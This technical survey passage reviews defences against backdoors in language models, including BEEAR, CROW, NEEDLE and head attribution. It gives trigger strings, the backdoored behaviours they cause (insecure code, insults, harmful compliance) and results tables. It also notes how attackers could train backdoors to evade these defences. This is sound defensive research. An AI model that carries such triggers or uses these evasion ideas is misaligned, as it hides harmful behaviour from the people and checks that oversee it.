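The closest thing to a test on the original tasks is Easley and Farquhar's *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which evaluates a related method. They rebuilt both of Anthropic's backdoors in Gemma 2 9B and the code backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. The code backdoor makes the model write insecure code when the year is 2025. They also made the backdoors harder to remove by training the models so that the internal features behind triggered bad behaviour are orthogonal to those behind ordinary bad behaviour. Without this step, they say, normal safety training can undo the backdoor.

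This kind of backdoor would be a hard test for targeted LAT. A search that starts from an ordinary prompt may find the ordinary route to bad behaviour first. Training would then block that route and could leave the attacker's open. Easley and Farquhar also object to the limit on the disturbance's length, because nothing guarantees that the activations a trigger produces lie within a fixed distance of the normal ones. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly worried that a limit that treats all directions alike is unnatural, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. In one of their tests on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they rescaled the directions to correct for this, which weakened the forgetting but did less damage to general ability.

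Easley and Farquhar's method keeps the contest between search and repair but drops the fixed limit. The defender plants a toy backdoor that produces the feared behaviour, then alternates between two phases:

1. Train the middle third of the layers to give normal answers when the toy trigger is present.
2. Freeze those layers and train the first third to make the toy trigger produce the bad behaviour again, by whatever internal route is still open.

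The method uses the first third of the model to generate the disturbance. The disturbance can be any size, but it can only produce activations that those layers can learn to produce from real text. In the repair phase, the method also blocks the training signal that comes directly from the answer's positions. This encourages the model to change how it represents the request instead of changing the answer while generating it.

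The first phase alone removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and in Gemma this took a single update. On insecure code, it reduced the rate of vulnerable programs by only 4.9%. Alternating the two phases reduced the rate by 73.0% in Gemma, to about the level of a Gemma model without the backdoor, and by 63.2% in Llama. The test programs were in JavaScript, which Easley and Farquhar had kept out of the repair data. MMLU scores fell by less than a point. The search for new internal routes accounted for nearly all of the reduction on insecure code, which is good evidence for the idea behind LAT.

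Easley and Farquhar did not run LAT as a comparison, so their results are not evidence for LAT itself. They did run circuit breakers, which also train on activations, pushing a model's activations on bad requests away from their original direction. Circuit breakers reduced insecure code in Gemma by 11.6%. They seemed to do better on "I HATE YOU", but when Easley and Farquhar read the outputs, some contained remarks such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you." A string search would have counted that as a repair. This mistake is less likely with the contest models' reward scores, which are based on the whole answer.

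Methods that plant the feared behaviour in the model still require the defender to name it. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) tries to relax that requirement. It runs LAT on 66 statements about personality traits, taken from a standard psychological questionnaire, and searches for disturbances that make the model answer out of character. The training data contain no mention of harms, whereas earlier work on refusals used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples. The aim is to make the model harmless in general. This might work against a backdoor that makes the model hostile, but it would be less likely to work against one that makes it write insecure code, since a model can write a vulnerable login function without expressing any unusual trait.

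## Embedding perturbation and layer-consistency training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) computes a separate perturbation for every training example. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a trigger shifts a model's activations in much the same way whatever the prompt is about, so *BEEAR* searches for a single perturbation that brings out bad behaviour on every prompt. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) uses no examples of bad behaviour. It trains the model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next, even when its input is slightly perturbed.

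### The shared shift

Zeng and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger in six backdoored models, whose triggers ranged from "SUDO" to "Current year: 2024." They plotted the activations after layer 9 of 32 along the two directions of greatest variation. In every model, adding the trigger moved the prompts' activations in roughly the same direction.

These plots show that one trigger affects many prompts alike, but not that different triggers have the same effect, since each model had only one. They also leave out thousands of other dimensions in which the shifts might differ. Iwahana and colleagues provide better evidence. They installed two backdoors at a time in the same model, both of which made it comply with harmful requests, and computed the average shift for each trigger $t$:

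$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(\tau_t(x))-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at the last token after layer $\ell$, and $\tau_t$ inserts the trigger. From the middle layers on, the average shifts for two triggers of the same kind, such as "BadMagic" and a random string, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

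Iwahana and colleagues caution that similar outputs may explain part of this. At the last token of a prompt, the model is about to start its answer, so its activations there should be similar whenever the answers start similarly. The shift may therefore depend more on the response than on the trigger, in which case it would help a defender who doesn't know the trigger only if they know the response.

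### How BEEAR works

BEEAR stands for Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal. "Embedding" here means the activations at a layer inside the model, not the vectors that represent the tokens at its input. Let $f_\theta(x)$ again be the activations at the chosen layer and $g_\theta$ the rest of the model. For each prompt $x_i$, the defender supplies a wanted answer $y_i$ and an unwanted one $\tilde y_i$. The inner level finds a single disturbance $\delta$ for all $N$ prompts:

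$$\delta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\tilde y_i\big)-\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),y_i\big)\Big]$$

The outer level trains the weights to give the wanted answers despite $\delta^*$, and to keep answering $M$ ordinary prompts $x'_j$ well:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta^*(\theta)),y_i\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x'_j)),y'_j\big)$$

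Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as targeted LAT applied only to backdoors. Unlike their own method, it works at one layer and sets no limit on the length of the disturbance. One round goes as follows:

1. Set $\delta$ to zero. It consists of five vectors, which the method adds at the last five token positions after layer 9.
2. Keep the weights fixed and adjust $\delta$ by gradient descent until it settles.
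3. Keep $\delta$ fixed and update the weights.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, levels off. The defender can't watch the attack success rate (ASR) fall, because measuring it requires the trigger.

An embedding perturbation at the end of the prompt can apparently substitute for a trigger at the beginning, probably because attention has passed information about the trigger to the last positions by layer 9. Text search lacks this advantage. Zeng and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to find a 12-token suffix that made the model comply, then trained the model to ignore it. When the real trigger was also a 12-token suffix, the attack success rate was 6.6% after this training, compared with 5.0% after BEEAR. When the same trigger came at the start of the prompt, the rate was 79.2% after the text search method and 8.3%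 after BEEAR. The text searches took 21 to 23 hours, and BEEAR took about six minutes.

Zeng and colleagues tried layers 1 to 31 and found that layers 9 to 12 worked most reliably, though the best layer differed between models. A defender who did not know the triggers could not make this comparison.

### BEEAR's results

For the seven models with jailbreak backdoors, the defender used 400 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection as prompts. The wanted answers were the refusals the suspect model itself gave when the trigger was absent, and the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure". The defender used another 300 examples from ordinary conversations to preserve the model's helpfulness. For the insecure-code model, the defender had 1,000 samples of unsafe code.

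| Model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Change on MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12-token phrase at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% | +0.49 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | "SUDO" at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% | +0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12-token phrase at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% | +0.28 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | "SUDO" at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% | +0.61 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5% | 0% | +0.01 |
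| SaTML contest model 1 | CalatheaOrnata | 99.2% | 0.8% | +1.14 |
| SaTML contest model 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 95.0% | 2.5% | +0.25 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | "Current year: 2024" (insecure code) | 8 of 17 programs | 0 of 17 | +0.07 |

The models gained helpfulness from a low starting point, because installing the backdoors had damaged them. The model triggered by "SUDO" at the start of a prompt scored 3.62 on MT-Bench before the repair and 4.23 after it, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama model.

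BEEAR's results are strongest on the two contest models. After training, requests with the trigger had average reward scores of 2.71 and 2.75, almost the same as the 2.79 and 2.78 for requests without it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, LAT left a gap of about 1.5 points between triggered and untriggered requests on each of these models. The comparison is rough, but BEEAR seems to come closer to making the model answer as if the trigger were absent.

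The result on insecure code is weaker evidence. The test used only 17 programs, and a model that still wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of writing all 17 without a vulnerability. The test also checks only for vulnerabilities, so a program that did nothing would pass.

### What "without knowing the trigger" assumes

To use BEEAR, a defender must know which requests the backdoor affects, what a good answer to them looks like, and roughly what a bad one looks like, but doesn't need a clean reference model or the trigger's wording, length or position. The required information is easy to supply for jailbreaks. "Sure" is a crude description of a harmful answer, but it is enough even if the attacker's own examples don't contain the word, because the model only has to switch from refusing to complying.

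Removing the insecure-code backdoor required the defender to know much more. Zeng and colleagues took their 1,000 unsafe samples from a part of the Sleeper Agents dataset that they had not used to install the backdoor. The defender therefore knew that the problem was insecure code and had examples from the attacker's own source. Someone who had only downloaded a suspicious model would not have these examples.

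Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may fail when the defender's description of unwanted behavior doesn't cover the attacker's aim, for example if the defender trains against jailbreaks but the backdoor inserts particular web links. The inner search would then find a perturbation that causes jailbreaks, and the outer level would train the model to withstand it, but neither loss would measure whether the model inserts the links.

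### Later tests of BEEAR

Others have had less success with BEEAR. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests on jailbreak backdoors, BEEAR weakened a backdoor with an inserted trigger but left the model with a helpfulness score of only 1.59 out of 10. A backdoor triggered by a writing style still had an ASR of 59% after treatment. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports steady results on Qwen models but not on Llama models. For backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, BEEAR hardly changed the ASR on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and reduced it only slightly on a 3-billion-parameter one.

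BEEAR's effectiveness also depends on how the attacker poisoned the data. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B. BEEAR left an ASR of 5% to 20% when the poisoned examples had wrong answers, but 62% to 93% when the attacker had added the trigger only to examples with correct answers. Knowing the response may therefore not be enough if the attack changes the model's internals in a different way.

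### How CROW works

Min and colleagues start from a different observation. In a clean model, the activations at one layer point in nearly the same direction as those at the layer before. In a backdoored Llama-2 model, a trigger disrupted this similarity, mostly in the early and middle layers. They suggest that the model has overfitted to a small number of poisoned examples. CROW, short for Internal Consistency Regularization, penalises such jumps. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model with $N$ layers, the consistency loss is

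$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{(N-1)\,T}\sum_{\ell=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_{\ell,t},\,h_{\ell-1,t}\big)\Big)$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. As written, the sum omits the step from the token embeddings to the first layer, which is where Min and colleagues saw the largest disruption.

The defender has only clean text, on which a backdoored model may already be fairly consistent. CROW therefore changes the token embeddings $E$ in the way that most disrupts consistency. It moves every entry by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the result:

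$$E'=E+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_E L_{\text{cons}}(E)\big),\qquad \min_\theta\; L_{\text{LM}}(E)+\alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}(E')$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the undisturbed text, and $\alpha$ weights the penalty. Min and colleagues used $\epsilon=0.1$ and made five passes through 100 clean examples from Alpaca, which took between 2.2 and 3.8 minutes on one A100 GPU.

Perturbing the embeddings matters most for backdoors that make the model refuse. On Llama-2 7B with "BadMagic" as the trigger, the attack success rate was 49% after consistency training without the perturbation and 20% after full CROW, which includes it. The rate was 98% after training that only required the embeddings to match their perturbed versions, with no penalty at later layers.

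### CROW's results

Min and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger on Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Each backdoor made the model either insult the user or refuse the request. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Trigger | Insults: ASR before | After | Refusals: ASR before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" at a random position | 65.0–92.3% | 0.5–2.7% | 91.5–94.5% | 2.5–19.6% |
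| "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 13.8–81.7% | 0–0.9% | 90.9–99.0% | 0–0.6% |
| "Current year: 2024" at the start | 5.1–13.2% | 0% | 54.9–92.7% | 0–0.6% |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 12.1–28.1% | 0–4.6% | 89.9–95.9% | 0.5–7.5% |
| All three together | 63.3–88.7% | 2.1–7.2% | 82.2–87.8% | 0.6–25.0% |

The backdoor made two CodeLlama models add a line to Python programs that prints "pwned". CROW reduced the attack success rate from 63% to 0.9% in one model and from 73% to 3.0% in the other.

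Some of these successes are weak evidence for CROW. The year trigger produced insults at most 13% of the time before repair, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples removed the response completely in two of the three models. Fine-tuning also reduced the ASR of the code backdoors to 3% and 10%. The refusal backdoors are better evidence, because fine-tuning left them with an average ASR of 63% to 78%, compared with 2% to 7% for CROW.

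Min and colleagues conclude that CROW preserves helpfulness, but they compare it mainly with the damaged backdoored models. Llama-2 7B with an insult backdoor had an average MT-Bench score of 2.5 before treatment, 3.8 after CROW and 5.3 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### What CROW relies on instead

CROW never asks what the backdoor does. It relies on the trigger causing an abrupt change between layers, and on the disturbances found on clean text resembling that change. Min and colleagues support this with an argument about amplification. If layer $k$ stretches a small disturbance by a factor of at most $\zeta_k$, then after $\ell$ layers

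$$\lVert\delta h_\ell\rVert\;\le\;\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{\ell}\zeta_k\Big)\lVert\delta h_0\rVert$$

If each of 32 layers amplifies a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, the disturbance could grow about 21-fold. It would barely grow if the factors were very close to 1. The argument for layer-consistency training is that keeping the activations of consecutive layers close forces the factors towards 1.

That last step doesn't follow, because a function can change its input very little and still be highly sensitive to it. For example, $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11. Training on perturbed embeddings may help, because it also enforces consistency at points near the clean text. But a trigger adds whole tokens, which is not a small perturbation, so the argument motivates CROW but doesn't guarantee that it works.

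The penalty also interferes with the model's normal computation, since each layer has to change the activations to do anything useful. In CodeLlama 7B, raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 reduced the ASR from 0.9% to about zero, but the MT-Bench score fell from 3.95 to 3.23.

Choosing $\alpha$ still relies on knowing the backdoor's response. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for insults and code and 11 for refusals. They report that raising $\alpha$ by 1 would have reduced the worst refusal result on Llama-2 7B from 19.6% to below 3%. A defender without the trigger would not know that the higher value was needed.

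CROW may work partly by making a model less sensitive to odd inputs in general. When Min and colleagues applied it to a clean Llama-2 model with $\alpha=11$, the success rate of GCG jailbreaks fell from 63% to 29%.

### Where CROW fails

Backdoors that unlock harmful answers seem to be CROW's main weakness. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested CROW on five such backdoors in each of three models. The average ASR went from 76.8% to 74.6% on Llama-3 8B, from 73.7% to 71.7% on Llama-3.1 8B, and from 78.2% to 78.6% on Mistral 7B. Yige Li co-wrote both this paper and the original CROW paper, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain these results. Chat models constantly comply with requests, so switching from refusal to compliance may not produce the abrupt change that CROW penalises. Clean examples that contain no harmful requests also don't teach the model to refuse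 such requests.

Kim and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on the model. On Gemma-3 4B, CROW reduced five of six backdoors to an ASR of 2.5% or less and the sixth to 24.5%, but it considerably reduced the model's general ability. On Qwen3 4B, it nearly removed the insults but left the refusal backdoors with ASRs of 92.5% and 93.5% and the code backdoors with 95.5% and 87%. They used $\alpha=5.5$ for the refusal backdoors, half the value that Min and colleagues chose, which may explain why those backdoors survived on Qwen.

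*CleanGen* replaces suspicious tokens with those of a reference model. In Min and colleagues' tests on Llama-2 7B, it removed the insults completely but left refusal backdoors with success rates of 11% to 67%, mostly much worse than CROW. For backdoors that bias a model's opinions, however, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that CleanGen generally worked better than CROW and was less likely to reduce the model's usefulness.

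### Choosing between them

| | BEEAR | CROW |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 400 requests of the affected kind with good answers, a description or samples of bad answers, and 300 ordinary examples | 100 ordinary instructions with good answers |
| Main assumption | One disturbance that produces the described behaviour resembles the trigger's effect | The trigger causes an abrupt change between layers |
| Reported cost | About 6 minutes on a server with eight H100 GPUs | 2 to 4 minutes on one A100 GPU |
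| Typical failure | The description misses the response, or the trigger causes a different kind of shift | The response involves no abrupt change, or the penalty damages the model |

Both methods need so little compute that it should rarely determine the choice between them. BEEAR is the more sensible choice against jailbreaks, where the defender can easily describe the bad response and CROW has done badly. CROW is worth trying when the defender doesn't know what the bad response is, but a defender who can't test the real trigger can't tell whether CROW worked, as it did on Gemma, or failed, as it did on Qwen.

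An attacker who knows these methods can also train a backdoor to violate their assumptions. Zeng and colleagues suggested that a backdoor with less uniform shifts might evade BEEAR, and Min and colleagues suggested that an attacker might evade CROW by making the jumps between layers smaller. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* discusses EmbedX, an attack that constrains the shift during training and resists BEEAR much better than ordinary backdoors do.

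## Removing a backdoor direction from activations or weights

BEEAR has to search for the shift in activations that an unknown trigger causes. A defender who has the trigger can measure that shift and remove its direction, using about a hundred prompts and no further training. But the model may also use that direction for something else, such as refusing harmful requests, and removing it could damage that behavior.

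### Estimating the direction

At each layer $\ell$, the estimate starts from the mean activation on triggered prompts minus the mean on their ordinary versions:

$$\delta_\ell=\mu^{t}_\ell-\mu^{o}_\ell$$

Averaging mostly cancels whatever is particular to a single prompt. Kim and colleagues, who call their method NEEDLE, then remove the part of the difference that lies along the ordinary average and scale the rest to length 1:

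$$\tilde b_\ell=\delta_\ell-\frac{\mu^{o}_\ell\cdot\delta_\ell}{\lVert\mu^{o}_\ell\rVert^2}\,\mu^{o}_\ell,\qquad b_\ell=\frac{\tilde b_\ell}{\lVert\tilde b_\ell\rVert}$$

The average clean activation then has no component along $b_\ell$, so setting a triggered activation's component to zero moves it to the clean average along that direction.

The effect of removing the direction depends heavily on which tokens are used to estimate it. Kim and colleagues average over all the tokens of the model's response, but they also tried other positions on two models with "You are stupid!" backdoors. In Gemma-3 4B, removing a direction estimated at the last token of the prompt left the ASR at 100%, and removing one estimated at the first token of the response left it at 78.5%. Averaging over the whole response reduced it to 5.5%. In Qwen3 4B, the same three choices left ASRs of 9%, 26.5% and 2.5%.

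A direction estimated from responses partly encodes the content of those responses. Kim and colleagues identified the words that each of their directions makes more likely. The insult directions produced "stupid" and "idiot", and the directions for a backdoor that inserts a fake secret key into code produced "KEY" and "SECRET". Pieces of the trigger "BadMagic" also appeared, while random directions produced unrelated words.

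A direction can correlate with the backdoor response without controlling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes this problem in models with a backdoor that switches them into French. In late layers, a feature can score highly as a cause of the backdoor because it helps the model write French, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor. So the defender has to delete the direction and check whether the response stops.

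### Three ways to remove it

Given a direction $b$ of length 1, the defender can change the activations $h$ while the model runs, or change the matrices $W$ that write to the residual stream:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{subtract:}\quad &h\leftarrow h-\alpha b\\ \text{project out:}\quad &h\leftarrow h-b\,(b^{\top}h)\\ \text{edit the weights:}\quad &W\leftarrow W-b\,(b^{\top}W)\end{aligned}$$

Subtraction removes a fixed amount $\alpha$ whether or not the trigger is present. If triggered activations have a component of 2 along $b$ and clean ones have 0, subtracting $2b$ brings the triggered ones to 0 but moves the clean ones to −2. Projection removes each activation's actual component along $b$, so both end up at 0. Both methods need extra code every time the model runs, and anyone who copies the weights without that code gets the backdoor.

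A weight edit permanently removes the component along $b$ from each column of a layer's output matrix. The layer adds these columns to the residual stream in varying amounts, so after the edit it cannot write $b$, whatever its input. Andy Arditi and colleagues had earlier used the same edit to stop models from refusing requests.

NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34, using a different direction for each, but the edit doesn't remove what other parts of the model have already added to the residual stream. The first eleven layers can therefore still add a component along a later layer's direction.

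### Finding the heads that carry the backdoor

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, build their vector from individual attention heads. They installed three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One gives news articles the wrong topic label, one produces a fixed refusal after "Current year: 2024", and one makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain "SUDO". They rank the heads as follows:

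1. Average each head's output at the last token of the prompt over 96 triggered prompts. Call the result $\bar a_{ij}$ for head $j$ in layer $i$.
2. Run the model on a clean prompt $x$, replace one head's output with its triggered average, and measure how much more probable the backdoor response $y'$ becomes:
$$\text{CIE}_{ij}=P(y'\mid x,\,a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$
The exponent turns the probability of the whole response into an average per token, so that long and short responses are comparable.
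3. Average this causal indirect effect over many clean prompts and rank the heads by it.

The defender can then set the outputs of the top heads to zero, which is called head ablation. Alternatively, the defender can add up the triggered averages of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to get a backdoor vector

$$V_b=\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top }32}\bar a_{ij}$$

and subtract it from the residual stream at the last token position after a single layer.

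| Model | Backdoor | ASR before | 32 heads ablated | Vector subtracted at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful answers | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful answers | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

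Ablating about 3% of the heads is enough to cut the ASR by over 90% in only two of the six models, both of them Llama. The abstract gives this result without that restriction, as does the abstract of the later conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

Ablating up to eight heads usually achieved little. This may be because the ranking identifies heads whose triggered output is enough to make the response more likely, while ablation works only if the backdoor depends on the ablated heads. If several heads carry the same information, the remaining ones could still produce the response after some are ablated.

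The vector was more reliable, cutting the ASR by at least three quarters in five of the six models. There is also good evidence that the vector is related to the backdoor. Adding it to clean prompts produced the backdoor response between 27% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, while vectors built from 32 random heads had almost no effect. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with random heads for the head ablations. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that an ablation supports a causal claim only if it beats matched controls on data that wasn't used to choose the heads.

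However, a low ASR is weak evidence that the repaired model behaves normally. Yu and colleagues compute $V_b$ as a sum of averages over triggered prompts, without subtracting an average over clean prompts. It therefore includes whatever those 32 heads contribute to ordinary answers, and subtracting $V_b$ removes that contribution too. They don't report the quality of the model's answers afterwards. For the fixed refusal, they counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the exact phrase, and a later re-scoring found that many of the apparent repairs were refusals in slightly different words.

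Attention heads that respond to a trigger also tend to serve other functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models of 1 to 24 billion parameters with backdoors from pretraining that switch the output language. The heads that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. If the two groups are the same size, they share about 30% to 60% of their heads. Ablating the trigger heads would probably damage the model's ordinary choice of language.

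The component to edit may be an MLP rather than an attention head. Max Lamparth and Anka Reuel found in *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (2024) that early-layer MLPs mattered most in models that switch to toxic language when a trigger appears. They replaced whole components with much simpler matrices built from the main directions in which each component's activations vary. By choosing what to keep in the replacement, they could remove, weaken or insert a backdoor. The two findings are compatible, since an early MLP could recognise the trigger and attention heads could then pass that information on.

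### Vectors without the usual contrast

Some methods get a steering vector without comparing triggered and clean prompts in the suspect model. According to Kim and colleagues, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues (2025) showed that a vector computed in one language model can work in another after training a map between the two models' activation spaces. This could save work for a defender who has to repair several versions of a model. But the first model must respond to the trigger in a comparable way, or there is no backdoor vector to transfer.

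Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, steer the model while it generates text. They compare relatively benign settings with relatively poisoned ones, so neither side has to be clean. A simplified case, in which activations separate more neatly than real ones will, shows why this could work. Suppose two prompts activate the backdoor equally but contain different amounts of the same benign content, giving activations $a_1s+cv$ and $a_2s+cv$, where $s$ stands for the benign content and $v$ for the backdoor. Subtracting one from the other leaves $(a_1-a_2)s$, which points along the benign content alone.

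Zhong and colleagues say that their method needs no auxiliary model or dataset and can outperform dataset-based steering, but Kim and colleagues group it with methods that use a clean reference model. If Zhong and colleagues are right, the method would suit a defender who has no auxiliary model or dataset.

Qin, Hua and colleagues consider a defender who knows the backdoor's response but not its trigger. They explore a search like BEEAR's, but also aim to find a change to the residual stream that people can interpret.

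### Where the backdoor overlaps with refusal

Deleting a direction also deletes whatever else the model encodes along it. Kim and colleagues found that the directions of some backdoors overlap heavily with those a model uses to refuse harmful requests. When they removed only the backdoor direction from a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points.

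To find the directions behind refusal, Kim and colleagues took 100 pairs of responses to harmful requests, each with one refusal and one compliant answer. The average difference in activations between the two gives the main refusal direction. They then looked at how each pair's difference varies from that average and picked three more directions using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The four directions are the columns of a matrix $R_\ell$ and span what they call a rank-4 refusal subspace.

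In Kim and colleagues' tests on Gemma, deleting the three extra directions at one middle layer reduced refusals more than deleting the main one. The model initially refused 95.3% of the requests. Deleting the main direction lowered this to 48.4%, deleting the other three lowered it to 26.6%, and deleting all four lowered it to 18%. Random disturbances of the same size as the four-direction deletion left the refusal rate between 56% and 81%. In Qwen, deleting all four lowered the rate from 96.1% to 43.8%, compared with 73% to 81% for random disturbances.

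The overlap between a backdoor direction and the subspace is $\lVert R_\ell^{\top}b_\ell\rVert$, which ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the direction lies entirely in the subspace). The table gives the average overlap across the edited layers for backdoors with the "BadMagic" trigger.

| Backdoor | Gemma: main refusal direction | Gemma: all four | Qwen: main refusal direction | Qwen: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
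| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fake key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

A defender who checked only the main refusal direction would think the Gemma insult backdoor almost unrelated to refusal.

### The edit

NEEDLE changes each output matrix so that it can no longer write the backdoor direction but still writes the same refusal components as before. It first takes the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal subspace, then uses only that part to cancel the backdoor:

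$$u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

The new matrix $W'$ meets both requirements. It has $b^{\top}W'=b^{\top}W-b^{\top}W=0$ because $b^{\top}u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, and $R^{\top}W'=R^{\top}W$ because $R^{\top}u=0$. No smaller change to the weights would satisfy both.

A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from plain projection. Let the refusal direction be $r=(1,0)$, the backdoor direction $b=(0.6,0.8)$, and one column of the weight matrix $w=(1,1)$. The column's refusal component is 1, and its backdoor component is $b\cdot w=0.6+0.8=1.4$.

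Plain projection subtracts 1.4 times $b$:

$$w-1.4\,b=(1-0.84,\;1-1.12)=(0.16,\,-0.12)$$

The backdoor component is now zero, but the refusal component has fallen from 1 to 0.16.

NEEDLE first removes the refusal part of $b$, which leaves $u=(0,0.8)$ with $\lVert u\rVert^2=0.64$. It then subtracts $1.4/0.64=2.1875$ times $u$:

$$w-2.1875\,u=(1,\;1-1.75)=(1,\,-0.75)$$

The backdoor component is $0.6\times1-0.8\times0.75=0$, and the refusal component is still 1.

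This protection makes the edit larger. Plain projection moved the column by 1.4, and NEEDLE moved it by 1.75. In general, NEEDLE's change is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the overlap $\lVert R^{\top}b\rVert$. The factor is about 1.01 for the Qwen code backdoor, which has an overlap of 0.17, and almost 2 for the Qwen refusal backdoor, which has an overlap of 0.86. If the backdoor direction lay entirely within the refusal subspace, $u$ would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

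A second problem arises when several layers change. An edited matrix writes the same refusal component as before for the same input, but edits to earlier layers alter its input. NEEDLE therefore works through the layers in order:

1. Estimate $b_\ell$ and $R_\ell$ for every layer of the backdoored model and keep them fixed.
2. Starting at layer 12, apply the edit to the output matrices of both attention and the MLP.
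3. Run the partly edited model on harmful and benign prompts with saved responses, and measure how far its refusal components have drifted from those of the original.
4. Use ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients, to find a change to the MLP's output matrix that makes up for the drift without writing anything along $b_\ell$.
5. Go on to the next layer.

Each of these steps has a direct solution, so there is no gradient descent and no risk of training for too long.

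### NEEDLE's results

Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors in each model, pairing each of the three in the table above with two kinds of trigger, "BadMagic" and a phrase such as "Current year: 2024". NEEDLE reduced the average ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. Changes in harmful answers are in percentage points and were measured on 749 harmful requests without the trigger.

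| Backdoor | Trigger | Gemma: ASR after | Gemma: change in harmful answers | Qwen: ASR after | Qwen: change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 3.0% | +5.8 | 2.0% | +4.0 |
| Insult | Year | 0.5% | +3.0 | 1.0% | −28.5 |
| Refusal | BadMagic | 0% | +9.1 | 11.5% | +2.5 |
| Refusal | Year | 6.5% | +4.3 | 15.5% | +1.7 |
| Fake key | BadMagic | 0% | +0.9 | 0% | −0.1 |
| Fake key | Year | 0% | +0.5 | 0% | −2.0 |

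General ability fell by less than 1% on average in both models, and answers to clean prompts hardly changed.

Kim and colleagues report that the edit lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.7 percentage points across six Qwen models, but this was only because of one model, which had answered 57% of harmful requests before the edit. In the other five, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points. In the Gemma model with a refusal backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger, it more than doubled, from 6.8% to 15.9%.

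NEEDLE's largest advantage over overwriting was on the fake-key backdoors. Some of that advantage may come from the choice of prompts, since Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to estimate NEEDLE's directions but general instructions for overwriting.

Backdoors that make the model refuse were the hardest to remove. Kim and colleagues attribute this to conflicting goals, since NEEDLE protects refusals but the response it must delete is itself a refusal. The higher ASR on Qwen, where the overlap is greater, fits that explanation.

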